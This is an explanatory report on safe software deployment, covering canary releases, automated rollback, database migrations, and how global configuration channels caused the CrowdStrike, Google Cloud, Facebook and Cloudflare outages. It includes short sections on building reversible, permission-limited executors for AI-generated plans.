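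Bake times are longest at the start because the team has the least evidence that the change is safe. As Brooker points out, waiting helps only if problems appear during the wait, and some faults take far longer than any bake time to appear. Amazon's storage service S3 still releases in regional stages, now across 39 regions, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk by two of its staff.

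AWS's published method relies mainly on alarms with fixed thresholds, whereas CAS and Kayenta compare two groups. The alarms cover failed requests, response times, processor and memory use, errors in logs and failed health checks. An alarm set at 1% failures would miss the shop's rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, which a comparison could detect. But an alarm on response times would catch a canary that overloaded a shared database and slowed both groups equally. AWS also watches the deploying team's other services. If any of them raises a serious alarm, AWS rolls back all of the team's deployments in that region, including harmless ones, so that nobody has to work out which change was at fault while customers wait.

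### How well canaries work

Canaries clearly stop some bad changes before they spread, but the published evidence does not show what share they stop. Most of that evidence comes from companies assessing their own tools.

The navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases could prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. Davidovich and Chamley, who worked at Waze and Google Cloud, report this estimate without explaining how it was made. Waze was still testing the deployment pipeline they describe, and a person checked each canary result. The estimate is at least plausible. If changes cause between 50% and 70% of incidents, canary releases would have to stop between a third and a half of those to prevent a quarter of all incidents.

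In its annual letter for 2022, quoted in *Inside Stripe's Engineering Culture* (Orosz, 2024), Stripe reported deploying its core payments software 5,978 times that year. Of those deployments, 1,100 (18%) failed its acceptance criteria and rolled back automatically. The count does not separate faulty versions from false alarms, and the criteria may have included tests as well as measurements of live traffic. Stripe also reported reliability above 99.999%, or at most about five minutes of downtime a year, so the rejected deployments cannot have done much harm. The checks may have caught faults early, or many of the rejected versions may have been sound.

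Davidovič and Beyer estimate that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a post-incident report. They add that Google groups without CAS have a noticeably higher rate of such reports, but those groups may also differ in how carefully they test or how complex their services are. The CAS team considered ignoring some failed evaluations as a more direct experiment. It expected no clear result, because so many other factors influence the size of an outage, so it instead studied large outages that CAS had missed but could have prevented with extra features. That was a good way to choose improvements, but it does not measure how many faults CAS catches.

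The most detailed figures are from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe a system that watches all of Azure's rollouts together. More than 300 deployments take place there every day, and about 45% of clusters (groups of machines) receive more than one a day, so a fault on an updated machine does not reveal which update caused it. Gandalf works in four steps:

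1. It predicts how often each type of fault should occur, using the past 30 days, and looks for counts more than four standard deviations from the prediction.
2. It counts each fault as evidence against updates that reached the same machine beforehand, with the most weight on those from the previous hour. Faults that came before an update count in the update's favour.
3. It drops an update from suspicion unless at least 80% of the machines with the fault had received it.
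4. A classifier trained on past cases decides whether the fault affects enough machines and customers to stop the rollout.

A quick analysis of the hour before and after each deployment takes about five minutes, and a slower one covers 30 days. Engineers can also give more weight to error types that strongly suggest a bug, which helps detect faults too rare to change the overall error rate.

For software on the machines that host customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures over eight months in 2018. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 92.4%. Recall is normally the share of real faults that a system catches, but Li and colleagues report 100% recall because no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. Smaller faults could have got through without lowering the score.

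The Gandalf paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall over more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage Azure's machines. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, which is a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The 99.8% is close to the share of all deployments in which Gandalf did not miss a problem. That share would be high even for a poor detector, because most deployments had no problem to miss. A recall of 94.9% is still impressive, though it counts only the misses that Microsoft's engineers later traced to a rollout.

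In one case, Gandalf recommended stopping an update in Azure's early "canary" regions. The responsible team believed from experience that the faults were unrelated to the update and had the block lifted. At the next stage, Gandalf again recommended stopping the update, and the team investigated and found a real bug. The fix had already gone out by the time customers in those regions reported problems.

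A later Microsoft system had a harder task than Gandalf and scored lower. *Aegis*, by Yan, Hsieh and colleagues, reports precision and recall of roughly 80% in a test on more than 700 deployments of three management services in early 2022. The system tries to trace faults in one service to changes in another. It also has fewer units to compare, because these services update a whole region or zone at once, and Azure had only about 50 public regions, compared with around a million individual machines. The faults it missed all appeared in signals that the experiment did not include. Yan and colleagues did not compare Aegis with Gandalf, because the two systems cover different things, so the lower scores do not show that Gandalf is the better detector.

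More recent accounts describe wider use of canaries but offer little new evidence of how accurate they are. In 2025, Slack described spending three months building automatic monitoring for its largest source of change-related incidents. It then spent another three months checking that the alarms matched real harm to customers, while engineers rolled changes back by hand. It automated the rollbacks only after that, and reports that many automatic rollbacks kept the effect on customers below 10 minutes.

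CloudKitchens, which runs delivery kitchens, treats canaries partly as protection against faults in AI-written code. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that more than 80% of its service releases go through a canary, and more than 95% for its most critical services. They credit the canary system with significant improvements in reliability. They also say AI-written code had not yet lowered quality there, because people were still inspecting it carefully, so the canary had not yet had to make up for weaker review.

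## When can a bad change be undone automatically?

A deployment system can safely undo a change on its own if four conditions hold. The old version must still run, it must be able to read the data that the new version wrote, the harm must stop when the change is removed, and the rollback tools must still work. A new delivery formula that stores no data and sends no messages usually meets all four conditions, but database changes often don't. A rollback also can't recall payments that the new version has already made.

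### How automated rollback works

Automated rollback needs an alarm on a metric, a stored copy of the earlier version, and a deployment system with permission to restore that version without human approval. Suppose the shop's new formula makes 20% of requests fail on the 10 canary servers. The alarm fires once the error rate has been too high for five minutes. The deployment system then stops the rollout, reinstalls the old package on the 10 servers, and checks that the alarm clears. If that takes another two minutes and the canary servers together handle 10 requests a second, about 840 requests fail.

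A failed installation can also trigger a rollback. In one tutorial, AWS sets a pipeline to roll back whenever a stage fails, then provokes a failure by deleting a file that the deployment needs. This trigger would miss a version that installs cleanly and then harms customers, so operators need the alarm as well. After a rollback, AWS advises engineers to consider reversing the change in other environments too, even if customers there have noticed nothing.

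Rollback has the great advantage of not requiring anyone to find the bug first. According to *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017), Google's teams roll back as soon as they reasonably suspect a release and investigate afterwards. The alternative is to "roll forward" by releasing a quick fix on top of the faulty version, but Google has often seen hurried fixes fail or make things worse. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2021) describes an example from Azure. On 29 February 2012, a leap-day bug took the service down, and the upgrade meant to fix it was incompatible with a network component, which caused another three-hour outage.

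Rollback works best soon after a release, but some faults appear months later. *Inside the 24 hours that broke Microsoft* (McLeod, 2026), for example, traces Microsoft's outage of November 2026 to a fix from July. After such a delay, many later changes may depend on the faulty one.

### Keeping the old version and the tools usable

Even a recent version may no longer work, because the services around it have changed. Rolling back one service can also break another. Suppose the delivery formula uses a feature introduced in release 8 of the shop's address service. If the address team rolls back to release 7, the formula fails. Hilton suggests waiting until release 9 is live before using the feature, so that rolling back one version doesn't remove it.

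The only good way to know that a rollback works is to try it. Engineers on Amazon's DynamoDB database learned that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the release (quoted in Willison, 2022). Before each deployment, they upgrade the software in tests, roll it back on purpose and check that it still works. Hilton recommends that any team that has not rolled back for a few weeks do so while the current release is healthy. If the rollback fails then, it is only an inconvenience, because the team can return to the newer version.

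To undo a change automatically, the deployment system must also be able to reach the servers. A bad network setting can cut off both customers and the tool that would restore the old setting. A machine that cannot start also cannot download a correction, so CrowdStrike's reversal of a faulty security update in July 2024 did not reach machines that had already crashed. Operators can reduce this risk by giving the rollback tool its own network path and storing the old version on each machine.

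### Data that the old version cannot read

According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common obstacle to rollback at Amazon is a change of protocol, the rules by which programs store or exchange data. If a new version compresses the files it saves, for example, the old version cannot read them. Some protocol changes are harder to spot because they alter only one number. For example, two servers might signal each other every five seconds to show that they are running, and close the connection if no signal arrives. If a release changes the interval to ten seconds, servers with the old version will disconnect from those with the new one.

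Dropping a database column causes a similar problem. Suppose the shop stores parcel weights in pounds, and a single release converts them to kilograms and drops the old column. If the release fails and engineers restore the old code, it will try to read a column that no longer exists. They could recalculate the weights in pounds. But if the column had held customers' delivery instructions, they would need a backup, and would lose any instructions added after it was made.

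The remedy is to expand the database first and contract it later, once nothing uses the old column.

| Step | Change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand | Add an empty kilogram column | Remove it; the old code never used it |
| 2. Write both | Release code that writes both columns and reads pounds | Restore the previous code; every weight is still there in pounds |
| 3. Backfill | Fill in kilograms for older parcels | Clear the new column and start again |
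| 4. Switch | Release code that reads kilograms but still writes both | Restore the code from step 2 |
| 5. Stop writing pounds | Release code that uses only kilograms | Restore the code from step 4 |
| 6. Contract | Drop the pound column | Restore a backup |

Engineers can reverse any of the first five steps without losing an order, but they cannot always reverse several at once. After step 5, new parcels have no weight in pounds, so the code from step 2 would fail on them.

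AWS uses a shorter form of the same method when it changes a storage format. In a "Prepare" phase, AWS updates every server to read the new format while still writing the old one. In an "Activate" phase, the servers start writing the new one. AWS can reverse either phase alone but not both together, so it usually waits a few days between them. It also confirms that every server has completed the first phase. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers is healthy, but any server that missed the first phase would be unable to read the new data.

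Tests can miss these faults if old and new versions never run together. AWS once had a test environment with only one server per service, and in another environment it updated all the servers at once to save time. AWS now tests a change by deploying it to about half the servers, then to the rest, and then rolling it back in the same stages.

Zhang and colleagues examined 123 failures in eight widely used open-source systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. They included only failures that happen exclusively during an upgrade, which left out ordinary bugs in new versions. About 63% occurred because two versions disagreed about the form or meaning of data. The data was in storage in 60% of those cases and in network messages in the rest. Two thirds of the 123 failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in general in an earlier study. In one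 HDFS upgrade, the new version read an old checkpoint, failed to build an index of the files, and saved a new checkpoint without it. The next time the system loaded, all the files were lost. Zhang and colleagues point out that returning to the old program does not easily repair such damage.

The study does not show how often rollback fails. Users who recovered by returning to the old version may never have filed a report, so the sample probably overrepresents difficult cases. It did find that developers had caught only 37% of the failures before release, although none needed more than three machines to reproduce and nearly 90% did not depend on timing. Such bugs are still common. Chameleon's *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer testing tool, reports 15 previously unknown ones in Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase. Six of them crash the whole cluster and four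 lose or corrupt data.

### Payments and messages already sent

Restoring the old version does not reverse what the new version has already done outside the system, so overcharged customers still need refunds. A refund is a compensating action, a new transaction that offsets an earlier one, and it can come too late for a customer whose account is already overdrawn. If the new version emailed customers the wrong price, the shop can only send a correction.

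A rollback can even charge customers twice. Suppose the new version records payments in a new field that the old version does not read. After the rollback, the old version treats paid orders as unpaid and charges for them again. The shop can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the payment service refuse duplicates. It can also hold the canary's emails in a queue until the canary passes, so a rollback can delete them before they are sent.

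### Overload that continues after a rollback

Sometimes the harm continues inside the system as well. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes failures in which a temporary problem overloads a system and the overload sustains itself. The usual mechanism is retries. When a server responds slowly, the programs that use it resend their requests, which adds to its load and slows it further.

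Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, express this as a condition. Let *L* be the load including retries, *C* the system's current capacity, and *m* the amount of capacity that the faulty change took away. Rollback gives back *m*, so the system remains overloaded if

*L* − *C* > *m*

Suppose the shop can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A faulty release cuts its capacity to 600, so *m* is 400. If the deployment system rolls back when retries have raised the load to 900, the restored capacity is enough and the shop recovers. If the load has already reached 1,500, the shop is still overloaded after the rollback. Requests keep timing out and being retried, even though customers are making no more purchases than usual. A fast automatic rollback can therefore prevent a metastable failure that a slower one could not end. *Formal Analysis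 of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a simulation in which a server's queue had not emptied 600 seconds after the extra load stopped.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that appeared to be metastable, though some reports had too little detail to be certain. Latent bugs and engineers' errors, such as faulty deployments, made up about 45% of the triggers. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In three cases engineers reversed a configuration change, but each time they also took other measures. During an AWS outage in April 2011 that lasted almost 67 hours, for example, they rejected some requests and added capacity. Rejecting requests, known as load shedding, was part of the recovery in over 55% of cases. It works by letting the server finish the requests it accepts before their senders give up.

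Such failures are rare, but companies accept some risk of them in return for efficiency. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. If a release empties the cache, the database faces ten times the load it can handle, and restoring the old code does not refill the cache.

### Knight Capital's reversal

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after a faulty deployment. An attempt to reverse the change made the problem worse.

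Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code for Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer have stopped when an order was complete.

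For a new trading programme due to start on 1 August 2012, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, resembling a staged rollout. The earlier stages revealed little because the orders that would use the new code did not arrive until 1 August. One technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

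When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag set, so Power Peg started on those servers too. The old version had been harmless before the release only because no order used the flag. An automated system that restored the previous version everywhere would probably have caused the same problem sooner.

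Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand the bug. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. One account that was filling with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have averted the incident.

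### What an AI plan's executor needs

An executor that carries out an AI's plan often has no previous version to restore. If it edits 400 customer records, it can undo the edits only if it saved the old values first. Before each step, it needs a reverse action and a copy of the data that action requires. It also needs a time limit on the reversal, because once staff have edited the same records, restoring the saved values would erase their work.

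Someone also has to test the reversal, ideally on a copy of the system and from every point where the plan might stop. A model's error about a database may appear in both the plan and the reversal it writes, so a second model's approval is weaker evidence than a successful trial. The order of updates also matters. When AWS changes a data format, it updates the programs that read the data before those that write it, and reverses that order for a rollback.

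The executor should be able to stop without undoing anything, which Knight could not do. The plan should not be able to affect the controls for stopping and restoring, because a step that changes permissions or networks could otherwise disable them. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) identifies this risk in upgrades to AI components, where a new version may fail in a way that leaves the system unable to roll it back or safely interrupt it. After any reversal, the executor should check both that the old data is back and that the harm has stopped.

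Steps that fail these requirements belong at the end of the plan, with their own approval. In the shop's plan to move its customer records, the executor could copy the records, keep both databases up to date, switch customers to the new one and wait a week. It could still go back at any point during these steps. Deleting the old database would then need a separate decision, and the evaluator should assume that nobody can reverse the deletion.

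## Why do some changes reach every system at once?

Some changes reach every system at once because operators have built separate, faster channels for them. Operators usually release new code in stages, but they often don't stage configuration, policy data, routing instructions or security rules, because they want every machine to have them within seconds or minutes. Five large outages between 2021 and 2025, at Facebook, CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and (twice) Cloudflare, began in channels that had weaker gates than code releases did, or no gates at all.

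The online shop could have the same weakness. Suppose its new delivery formula reads a table of prices by country, and all 1,000 servers load a fresh copy of the table every minute. The formula passes its canary and reaches every server. A week later, someone saves a table with the price for Norway left blank, and the formula crashes when it reads a blank. All 1,000 servers fail within a minute. The formula's canary could not have revealed the bug, because the table had no blanks at the time. The new table then went to every server without a canary.

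### Why operators want the speed

Security companies want to update their systems quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. Cloudflare, which runs servers in hundreds of cities to speed up websites and block attacks, refreshes its bot-detection data every few minutes. CrowdStrike sends out descriptions of suspicious behaviour as data files so that it can respond to new threats without releasing new code.

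Customers also expect their own settings to take effect immediately. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan after its two outages, explains that a new security rule or internet address record reaches 90% of its servers within seconds. Quicksilver, the software that distributes these changes, also carried the settings that Cloudflare's own engineers changed.

Other data has to be the same everywhere. If a cloud customer has one worldwide limit on requests, a region with an out-of-date limit could accept too many requests or refuse valid ones. Routers need prompt updates too, because traffic sent along a dead route is lost.

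Speed also helps in an emergency. A kill switch, a control that disables a faulty feature, is of little use if it takes four days to reach every region. Operators therefore have good reasons to keep a fast channel, but engineers can then also use it for changes that are not urgent. Cloudflare concedes in its repair plan that near-instant deployment is rarely necessary.

### Facebook: a command to the whole backbone

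Facebook's backbone is the private fibre network that connects its data centres. Engineers routinely take parts of it offline for repairs. During one such repair on 4 October 2021, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook (2021) explains that an audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

The audit was a check before execution, and Facebook's account mentions no later gate, such as a trial on one link. Once the audit failed, nothing limited how far the command's effects spread. The account also doesn't explain why a command for assessing capacity could disconnect anything. Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, but Facebook would not add to its published account, so the exact command and bug remain unknown.

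An automatic safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller facilities answer DNS queries, which translate a website's name into a numerical address. Any facility that lost contact with the data centres stopped announcing its DNS servers to the rest of the internet. The rule is sensible when one facility has a bad connection, because users can reach another. But when the backbone went down, every facility lost contact at once and stopped announcing its servers, so Facebook's DNS servers became unreachable although they were still running.

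The failure also disabled the tools engineers needed to repair it. Facebook's separate network for reaching its equipment in emergencies was down too, and many internal tools failed because they depended on DNS. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. They then restored services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the electrical systems and caches.

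### CrowdStrike: a content file that passed validation

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, includes a sensor that runs on customers' computers. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. CrowdStrike tested new sensor code extensively, then released it to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, the data files that describe suspicious behaviour, passed an automatic validator and then went to all customers together, and they could not delay it.

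The fault began with sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024, which introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the 21st field always contained a wildcard during testing. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never needed the missing value. The four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April also used a wildcard in that field.

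On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific criterion in the 21st field. The validator approved that rule because it checked it against the definition, which listed 21 fields, rather than against the 20 values the code would supply. When a sensor applied the rule, it tried to read a 21st value past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file containing the rules after 78 minutes.

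CrowdStrike says it released the rules because a stress test in March had succeeded, it trusted the validator, and the earlier rules had worked. Neither the stress test nor the earlier rules had exercised the faulty field, so they were no evidence that it worked. Microsoft's certification of the sensor had a similar gap, because the certification tests use the content files current at the time and CrowdStrike can send new ones the next day.

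A canary would probably have caught this fault within minutes, because the sensor applied the new rule the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, and a crashed computer is easy to detect. CrowdStrike has since added a canary stage for each new rule, followed by successively larger groups of machines with bake time between them. Customers can now choose when and where they receive the content. The company also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.

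### Google Cloud: new code that never ran

Google released the code behind its June 2025 outage in stages, but the faulty part did not run until the rollout was over. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in full as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), concerns a program called Service Control. The program checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Every region runs its own copy with its own policy database, which should limit a fault to one region.

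On 29 May, Google added a new type of quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code would run only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none did during the rollout. The regional releases therefore showed that the new version did not break existing functions, but they did not test the new check. The code did not handle errors properly, and Google had not put it behind a feature flag.

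On 12 June, someone added a policy with unintended blank fields. Quota settings apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the policy to every region's database within seconds. Each region's copy of Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, and crashed again after restarting. Running a separate copy in each region gave no protection because every copy read the same bad data.

Google had built in a "red button" to turn off the new check. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. Most regions then recovered, but in us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

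Google's report states that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. That seems right only if engineers had used the new kind of policy, with blank fields, before turning the flag on everywhere. If the first such policy had arrived a week after that, the result would have been the same. Google also promised to audit every system that uses globally copied data and to spread such data gradually, with time to detect problems, even where the business wants it everywhere at once.

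### Cloudflare: a file in November and a switch in December

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a gradual change to database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was updating a cluster of machines so that users could see details of more tables. Every five minutes, a query on that cluster generated a "feature file", a list of the traits that a machine-learning model uses to distinguish bots from people. The query did not specify a database, so on machines with the new permissions it returned many traits more than once, and the file grew.

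Cloudflare's servers could load at most 200 traits, far more than the 60 or so in normal use, but the enlarged file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled, but it must have more than tripled to go from 60 traits to more than 200.) The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling program crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could turn away real people.

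The size limit detected the bad file only after it had reached the whole network, and the program crashed when it could have kept using the previous file. Cloudflare had not checked the file as strictly as it would have checked a customer's. One of its first promises afterwards was to check its own generated files just as strictly.

Rolling out the database change gradually even made the fault harder to diagnose. At first, only some machines in the cluster had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad depending on where the query ran. The entire network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors.

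The second outage came on 5 December. Cloudflare was protecting customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers raised a memory limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte to inspect larger requests, and released the change in stages. During the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new limit. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off.

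The engineers used a kill switch that relied on the global configuration system, which did not roll out changes in stages. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they followed the standard procedure, which had worked several times before. But nobody had ever used the switch on a rule that runs another set of rules. The older traffic program correctly skipped the rule, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it look for the rule's results anyway. It found none and returned an error.

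The outage affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles and lasted 25 minutes, equivalent to about seven minutes of total failure. If the switch had gone to only 1% of servers for those 25 minutes, the harm would have been equivalent to about four seconds of total failure. The staged rollout of the memory limit had revealed a problem with the testing tool while there was time to deal with it, but the engineers then dealt with it through a channel that had no staged rollout.

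The fast channel also carried the correction, which reached the whole network in about a minute. Automatic alarms had fired within three minutes of the original change, so operators spent most of the outage finding the cause and getting access to the right tools. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches as a reliability feature, arguing that operators cope better with surprises if they have more ways to alter a running system.

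### Cloudflare's repair programme

Cloudflare began work on gradual releases for configuration after the November outage, but it had not finished by 5 December. Two weeks later it announced "Code Orange: Fail Small", a programme that took priority over all other engineering work. Its main aim was to release configuration the way Cloudflare already released code, which went first to its employees' traffic, then to free customers and then to growing shares of everyone else. For code releases, each team decided which measurements counted as success or failure, and a failure triggered an automatic rollback.

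Cloudflare had intended to finish the work by the end of March 2026, and its *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that it was complete. The central part is a system called Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Teams can define what goes into the package, which might be a data file like the one in November or a control flag like the one in December. Teams could stage configuration changes before Snapstone, but each had to do a lot of work to set this up, and many had not.

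The programme also changed what happens when bad data gets through. A server that cannot read a new configuration file should now keep the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no old file, each product either lets traffic through without the affected feature ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail close"). Failing open could let an attack through, but Cloudflare chose it for the bot file because a website with weaker bot detection is better than one that is down.

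Because security controls had delayed the repairs in both outages, Cloudflare created backup ways for staff to access 18 important services. More than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare also wrote a set of coding rules, the Codex, which AI reviewers apply to every code change. If a change seems to break a rule, it needs extra human review. Cloudflare believes that these rules would have stopped both outages at code review. That is plausible for the two bugs, but some of the rules were drawn from those outages, so the outages are a poor test of whether the Codex would prevent the next one.

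According to the announcement, internal configuration changes "in most cases" no longer reach the network instantly. Snapstone protects a type of configuration once a team has added it to the system, typically after a risk review or an incident has shown that it is dangerous. A channel that nobody has recognised as dangerous could therefore still lack gates.

### What later incidents show about the repairs

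The most informative incident came during the programme, on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, for Cloudflare to announce to other networks. Staff had been removing unwanted prefixes by hand, which was risky, so an engineering team automated the job as part of Code Orange. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new task was supposed to request a list of the prefixes awaiting deletion. It left one value in the request empty, and the server instead returned every customer's prefixes, which the task then began to delete.

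In 50 minutes the task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes, roughly a quarter, before an engineer identified and stopped it. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. Deleting prefixes one after another limited the harm, because a slow change gives people time to notice a fault. But this was not a staged rollout, because there was no check between deletions that could stop the task automatically.

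Stopping the task did not bring the prefixes back. Many customers could announce theirs again through Cloudflare's website, but about 300 prefixes had also lost their settings, which engineers had to restore. The published timeline shows that this work ended about five hours after the first withdrawals, although the same report gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes. Cloudflare was building a system that could have returned the prefixes to a saved state almost immediately, but it was not yet in use. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that work meant to improve reliability had contributed to the outage.

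This outage shows that the repairs were incomplete in February, but it can't show how well the finished programme works. Cloudflare has had incidents since then, including three in one week of November 2026:

- outages.live's *Increased HTTP 5xx Errors in Brussels* (2026) records raised error rates at a single location on 23 November.
- APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare incident* (2026) records a delay on 25 November in applying customers' changes to some firewall rules.
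- outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026) records a partial failure on 26 November of the tools customers use to manage their accounts. Cached files and security features were unaffected.

None of these notices gives a cause. The Brussels errors could have come from a bad change that Snapstone contained, or they could have had nothing to do with a change. All three incidents were limited, as Cloudflare would hope, but they are not clear tests of the repairs.

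The absence of another global outage is modest evidence that Cloudflare's repairs worked. Before November 2025, by its own account, Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic, so a few months without one would have been normal even without repairs. In mid-August 2026, its list of post-mortems had nothing newer than the May announcement, but the list also left out the February outage, so it is unreliable. A count of the faulty configuration changes that Snapstone has stopped at an early stage would be better evidence, but the May announcement does not include one.

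### A gate protects only its own channel

In four of the five outages, the operator had a staged rollout for something closely connected to the fault.

| Outage | What went out in stages | What went everywhere at once | How the fault got past the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Nothing mentioned in Facebook's account | A maintenance command | A bug stopped the audit tool from blocking it |
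| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Sensor code | A file of detection rules | The validator checked for 21 values when the code supplied 20 |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New quota-checking code | A policy with blank fields | The regional rollout passed code that had never run |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A change to database permissions | A generated feature file | Only the receiving servers checked the file's size, and they crashed |
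| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A larger memory limit | A switch that turned off a testing tool | The standard procedure had never covered this type of rule |

These rollouts gave little protection because the harmful change bypassed them. The faulty code had been in place for two weeks at Google, and for almost five months on CrowdStrike customers' computers, before new data triggered the fault. In Cloudflare's November outage, the permissions reached the database gradually, but every file the database produced went to the whole network. Operators therefore have to track a change's outputs, as well as the change itself, to know what it can affect.

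The changes were also small: one detection rule, one policy and one switch. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes the December change as "seemingly innocent". The number of systems a change reaches before the next check is a better guide than its size to how much scrutiny it needs. Reviewers naturally give more attention to a thousand lines of new code than to a single setting, but the thousand lines may do less harm if they go to 10 servers and the setting goes to all 1,000.

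These changes did not clearly need to be so fast, either. CrowdStrike's new rules were meant to gather information about possible attack techniques, and Cloudflare's testing tool did not affect customers. An hour's delay would probably have done little harm in either case. An operator could release configuration changes in stages by default and keep the instant channel for emergencies, recording who used it and why.

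Staging doesn't have to make frequently updated data very stale. Suppose a file changes every five minutes and each version takes 15 minutes to spread. The operator can start a new version while earlier ones are still spreading, so the last servers always have a file about 15 minutes old. That would probably be acceptable for most bot detection. If it isn't, the servers must be able to reject a bad file and keep the old one. This protection is useful even with staging, because some faults will pass every stage.

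An operator also needs a complete list of its fast channels, which can be hard to compile. Besides settings and security rules, the list would include maintenance commands, scheduled clean-up tasks, kill switches and automatic safety rules like the one that removed Facebook's DNS servers from the internet. The October 2025 outages of Azure Front Door and Amazon's DynamoDB also involved configuration or address records.

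An AI's plan may use several of these channels. Suppose an agent proposes to update the shop's checkout program on 10 servers, watch it for an hour, and turn off an old fraud rule that conflicts with it. The canary covers only the checkout program. If the fraud rule is a global setting, turning it off changes all 1,000 servers at once, even though it is one short line in the plan. An evaluator therefore needs to know which channel the executor will use for each step, how many systems the step will reach, and how quickly. The executor's permissions should enforce the same limits, because an agent that can release code only in stages but can edit any global setting can still take down the whole shop.

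## Which faults appear only after a rollout has finished?

A rollout can finish without exposing a latent defect, which is faulty code that runs harmlessly until some later condition triggers the fault. A longer bake time or more canary servers will catch some latent defects but are almost useless against others.

### Five kinds of delay

Some faults build up slowly. A program leaks memory if it keeps reserving memory and never releases it. Suppose each of the shop's servers has 8 gigabytes free and the new delivery formula leaks 10 megabytes an hour on each one. The servers will run out after 800 hours, or about 33 days. An alarm set at 90% memory use would not go off for most of that time, but a check on the trend could find the leak within a day. Frequent releases tend to hide leaks, because each one restarts the program and frees its memory. A team that releases every week may first see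 the fault when it stops releasing over a holiday.

Other faults appear only on a particular date. A server proves its identity with a certificate, a file that is valid only until a set day. If a release installs a certificate that lasts 90 days, every stage of the rollout passes, but all 1,000 servers lose their connections at once when the certificate expires. A date also triggered Azure's leap-day bug of 2012. Live traffic is a poor test for these faults, but a tool can read the expiry date in advance, and engineers can run tests with the clock set forward.

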